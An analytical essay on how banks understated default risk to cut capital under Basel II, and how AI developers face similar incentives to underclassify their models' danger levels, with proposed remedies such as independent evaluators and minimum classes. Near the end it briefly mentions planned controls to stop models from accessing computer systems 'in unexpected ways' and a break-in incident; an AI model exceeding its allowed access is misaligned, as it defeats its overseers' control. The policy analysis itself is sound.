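Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 of equity for every €100 it lent, whether the borrower was solid or struggling. The bank could charge a struggling company more interest, which gave it a reason to seek out the riskiest borrowers in each group.

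Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let a bank calculate a loan's risk weight from its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default within a year. The weight rises steeply with that probability for the safest borrowers and more slowly for the rest. In German data, €100 of unsecured lending required €5.19 of equity at the median probability of 0.38%, and €6.09 at 0.54%. A bank that reported the lower probability instead of the higher one therefore needed 90 cents less equity per €100 lent.

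A bank had to use a risk model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, and then had to check it every year against actual defaults.

### One company with two ratings

German supervisors approved these risk models for one group of loans at a time, so between 2008 and 2012 the banks adopting the new method still had some loans under the old one. They reported default probabilities for both, but the probability affected required equity only under the new method. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this difference to test whether banks rated borrowers differently when the rating affected the equity they had to hold. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new method, but they made about half of the loans.

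A company that borrowed from two of these banks might have one loan under each method. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because a German company that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the reported probability was 22% to 29% lower when it determined how much equity the bank had to hold. Correcting an error of that size would have raised the equity required for a loan to a median borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

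The banks' lower estimates proved too low. In each of the five years, more borrowers rated under the new method defaulted than the banks had predicted. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average predicted default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%, about nine times as high. Behn and colleagues calculated that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of equity, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans.

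The bias was larger where a bank had more to gain. Banks with little spare equity reported lower probabilities for the same company than better-capitalised banks did, and so did banks that relied more on income from lending. The banks seem to have had some idea of the real risk, because they charged more interest on loans under the new method (an average of 8.8%, compared with 7.9% on the others) even though they had reported those loans as safer.

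These results could have arisen without fraud. The reported probabilities did not fall significantly when banks moved existing borrowers to the new method, but the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have had less reason to record discouraging impressions that a supervisor would struggle to check, such as doubts about a company's managers. A risk model can pass inspection and then become less accurate because of what people enter into it.

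Supervisors approved the better risk models first, which should have made the figures under the new method more accurate, even if the loans that moved first differed from the rest. The financial crisis can't fully explain the gap either, because the gap persisted after the German economy recovered.

### Fifteen banks that shared loans

In the United States, banks often lend to a company together as a syndicate, and regulators collect risk estimates from the larger banks. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) examined 14,870 of these shared loans from 2010 to 2013. They compared the default probabilities reported by 15 banks with the median for the same loan. On average, the most optimistic bank's estimates were 25% below the median and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it.

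Banks with less equity tended to report lower probabilities of default. The difference between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change the required equity for a typical loan by as much as a third. The same pattern appeared within individual banks as their capital changed, so a bank's lasting appetite for risk can't easily explain it. It was stronger for privately held borrowers, which outsiders know less about.

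This comparison shows which banks were more optimistic than others, but not which were right. Some of the disagreement was probably ordinary error. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely different default probabilities for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low.

The German and American studies disagree about where the bias was largest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, where they argue that a small cut in a low probability saves the most equity. Plosser and Santos found that the link with scarce equity was stronger for risky borrowers, where they argue that a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same curve. The studies measured the bias differently, which may account for some of the disagreement, but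 if a theory can explain either pattern, neither pattern is much evidence for it. The link with scarce equity is more convincing because both studies found it.

### How an output floor limits the gain

Regulators kept the banks' risk models but limited how much equity a bank could save by using them. Under the Basel reforms of 2017, a bank adds up its loans, each multiplied by its risk weight, and compares the total with what the standard method would give. The total that counts is

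max(total from the bank's models, 72.5% × total from the standard method).

This minimum, called the output floor, would require at least €5.80 of equity per €100 of lending with a standard weight of 100%. The safest quarter of the German loans required only €1.90 on the banks' own figures, but would have required €6.10 at actual default rates. A floor on those loans alone would have closed most of the gap. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank can offset very low figures for some loans with higher figures for others.

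The floor does not make the estimates more accurate. Once a bank reaches it, neither reporting a lower probability nor choosing a safer borrower reduces the capital it must hold, so part of the problem with Basel I returns. Behn and colleagues still suggest that simpler rules with less discretion could work better, because supervisors have trouble detecting strategic errors under complicated ones.

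US regulators have taken longer to settle their version of the Basel reforms. In March 2026 they withdrew a 2023 proposal and issued new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

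### When a lower class pays

Plosser and Santos note that US banks faced no specified penalty when their risk models performed badly. They cite earlier work showing that people report their own behaviour honestly only if the expected punishment for hiding it exceeds the cost of reporting it. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that assigns its own class. Let C be the cost it avoids by choosing a class that is too low, p the chance that somebody proves the class wrong, and F the resulting penalty, including lost customers as well as fines. The lower class pays when

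C > p × F.

Suppose reporting the correct class would cost a developer $40 million in security, screening and delayed sales. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $200 million, the expected penalty is only $20 million, so the developer gains by reporting a lower class. The table shows the results for different values of these invented figures, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost avoided | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
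|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Class too low |
| Certain detection, but only a small fine | 40 | 100% | 1 | 1 | Class too low |
| Outside assessor | 40 | 30% | 200 | 60 | Right class |
| Minimum class that secures most of the safeguards | 15 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Right class |
| Four small steps in place of one large one | 10 | 10% | 200 | 20 | Right class |
| Four small steps, each harder to prove wrong | 10 | 4% | 200 | 8 | Class too low |

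The $1 million fine in the second row is California's maximum for a single violation. It would not deter this developer even if detection were certain, so deterrence would have to come mostly from damage to its reputation.

Outsiders don't know any of the three quantities well for a real AI company. Developers rarely publish what a higher class would cost them, and nobody can say how many customers would leave over a wrong class. The chance of detection is probably lowest for borderline models, because nobody can prove that either class is wrong. Developers also have the most room for judgment on those models.

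Economists could detect the banks' bias because many companies default each year and several banks often rate the same company. Researchers who study AI severity classes have no such record of outcomes, and they can rarely compare ratings because usually only the developer assigns a class to its model.

A developer can also underclassify without meaning to, if it examines unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The developer accepts a low result, but repeats the test once after a high result and uses the second result. If the errors are independent, a harmless model ends up in the high class only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), while a dangerous model ends up in the low class 19% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). The developer runs each test honestly, but retesting only high results nearly doubles the rate of the error that saves it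 money.

### Where a developer can argue a class down

A developer can lower a model's class at several points without changing the model:

- **Wording of the threshold.** Anthropic redefined its novel-weapons threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5.
- **Choice of tests.** Boeing's simulator trials for MCAS left out the alarms that a real sensor failure would set off.
- **Effort in drawing out capability.** In one test of Mythos 5.1, outside reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.
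- **Comparison baseline.** The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve.
- **Credit for safeguards.** Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, training a model to refuse could lower its score after safeguards.

These examples show how much the class depends on choices the company makes itself, though they do not establish that anyone was trying to get a lower one.

Most companies' written policies do little to limit those choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions for them. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.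 Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. These scores cover what is in the policies, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

### When a higher class pays

A developer may also gain from a class that is too high. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. A high class also gives the developer a respectable reason to restrict access, which it might want to do anyway if it is short of computing power or prefers to serve its most valuable customers. If the higher class brings in an extra A in revenue or investment, its net cost is C − A, so the developer gains by overclassifying when A is larger than C. It also runs little risk of a fine for excessive caution.

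Some weak evidence fits the advertising motive. Sam Altman publicly claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High for cybersecurity, which went further than OpenAI's system card. The claim may have been useful publicity, but it may also have been a simplification or a sincere warning.

The evidence on restricted access is also ambiguous. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to trusted partners such as big technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. A company using safety as an excuse for exclusivity might do this, but so might one worried about attackers.

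A bank can report high risk without a commercial motive. The most cautious bank in the American study reported default probabilities well above its peers', even though high estimates normally require a bank to hold more equity and bring it no publicity. Caution or a poor method can also lead to high severity classes for AI hazards. Overclassification is still harmful because it can keep legitimate users from a useful model.

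The evidence for a downward bias is much stronger in banking than in AI. The most direct evidence about AI is Holden Karnofsky's statement that he had felt pressure at Anthropic to find that a model had not crossed an upper threshold. Companies' decisions broadly fit the formula. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted higher classes for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra when they could afford the extra safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its default rule when a higher class might have forced it to pause. But two companies and a few models are a small sample, and the companies may have accepted the higher classes partly for their advertising value.

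### Ways to reduce the incentive

An outside classifier can make underreporting more likely to be detected, or remove the conflict of interest if its decision is final. The German case suggests that approving a company's method is not enough, because supervisors had approved the banks' risk models before the bias appeared. Independent ratings of the same borrowers may work better. Behn and colleagues found less bias for companies with external credit ratings, though only 0.1% of the companies in their sample had one. In the American study, the link between scarce equity and low estimates was also weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which outsiders know more about.

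AI regulators could copy this by having two or three evaluators class each model separately. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may report what they expect other banks to report if they know that regulators will compare the reports. Evaluators should therefore submit their classes before they see each other's or the developer's. They would also need enough access to run good tests, and enough other income to disagree with a developer without fearing the loss of their next contract.

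If doubtful cases go into the higher class by default, a developer can't avoid the cost of that class just by testing badly. This rule encourages the developer to look for better evidence, but also to choose tests that will result in a lower class. Whoever checks the evidence should therefore have a say in which tests count. The developer also shouldn't be able to repeal the rule when it becomes expensive.

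Minimum classes would work like the output floor. For example, if a model performs as well on certain tests as one already in a high class, a regulator could require it to start in that class too. The developer would then have less to gain from optimistic estimates. The minimum would have to rely on simple measures and would apply to some harmless models, so developers would need a way to appeal. Developers might also design models to fall just below the threshold, as banks once sought out the riskiest borrowers within each broad group.

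Smaller cost steps between classes reduce what a developer gains by reporting one class too low. If one $40 million step becomes four $10 million steps, a developer may no longer find it worthwhile to underclassify. But smaller errors are harder to prove, and the last row of the table shows how this can cancel the benefit. Basel II's risk weights changed almost continuously, yet banks still understated risk. But a bank can add up small savings over thousands of loans, while an AI developer releases only a few major models a year. Smaller steps would probably help most at the top of a scale, where moving up one class might otherwise stop a company from selling its best model.

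Expensive requirements can also favour large companies. Only the biggest German banks could afford the new method, and they increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. A regulator that required several outside evaluations of each model might need to subsidise the evaluations for smaller developers.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to a limited form of outside checking. In September 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines for the six companies.

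By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

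According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the planned controls are meant to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". They would address incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but they have little to do with severity classes. The commitments in the White House statement, as reported, do not include a check by an auditor of whether a company put its model in the right class.

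An auditor could still make underclassification easier to detect if the company let it see unpublished test results and publish its disagreements. It would do less to increase the penalty, since breaking a voluntary pledge carries no fine in itself. Each company also hires its own auditor, which may hesitate to upset its client. German bank supervisors were not hired by the banks and could refuse to approve a risk model, yet the banks still understated their risks.

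The companies could make the audits more useful at little cost. Each could give its auditor the test results without the company's own conclusion, ask the auditor to assign a class, and publish both. After a few dozen models, researchers could check whether the companies' classes were usually lower than the auditors', and whether the gap was larger when the higher class would have cost the company more.
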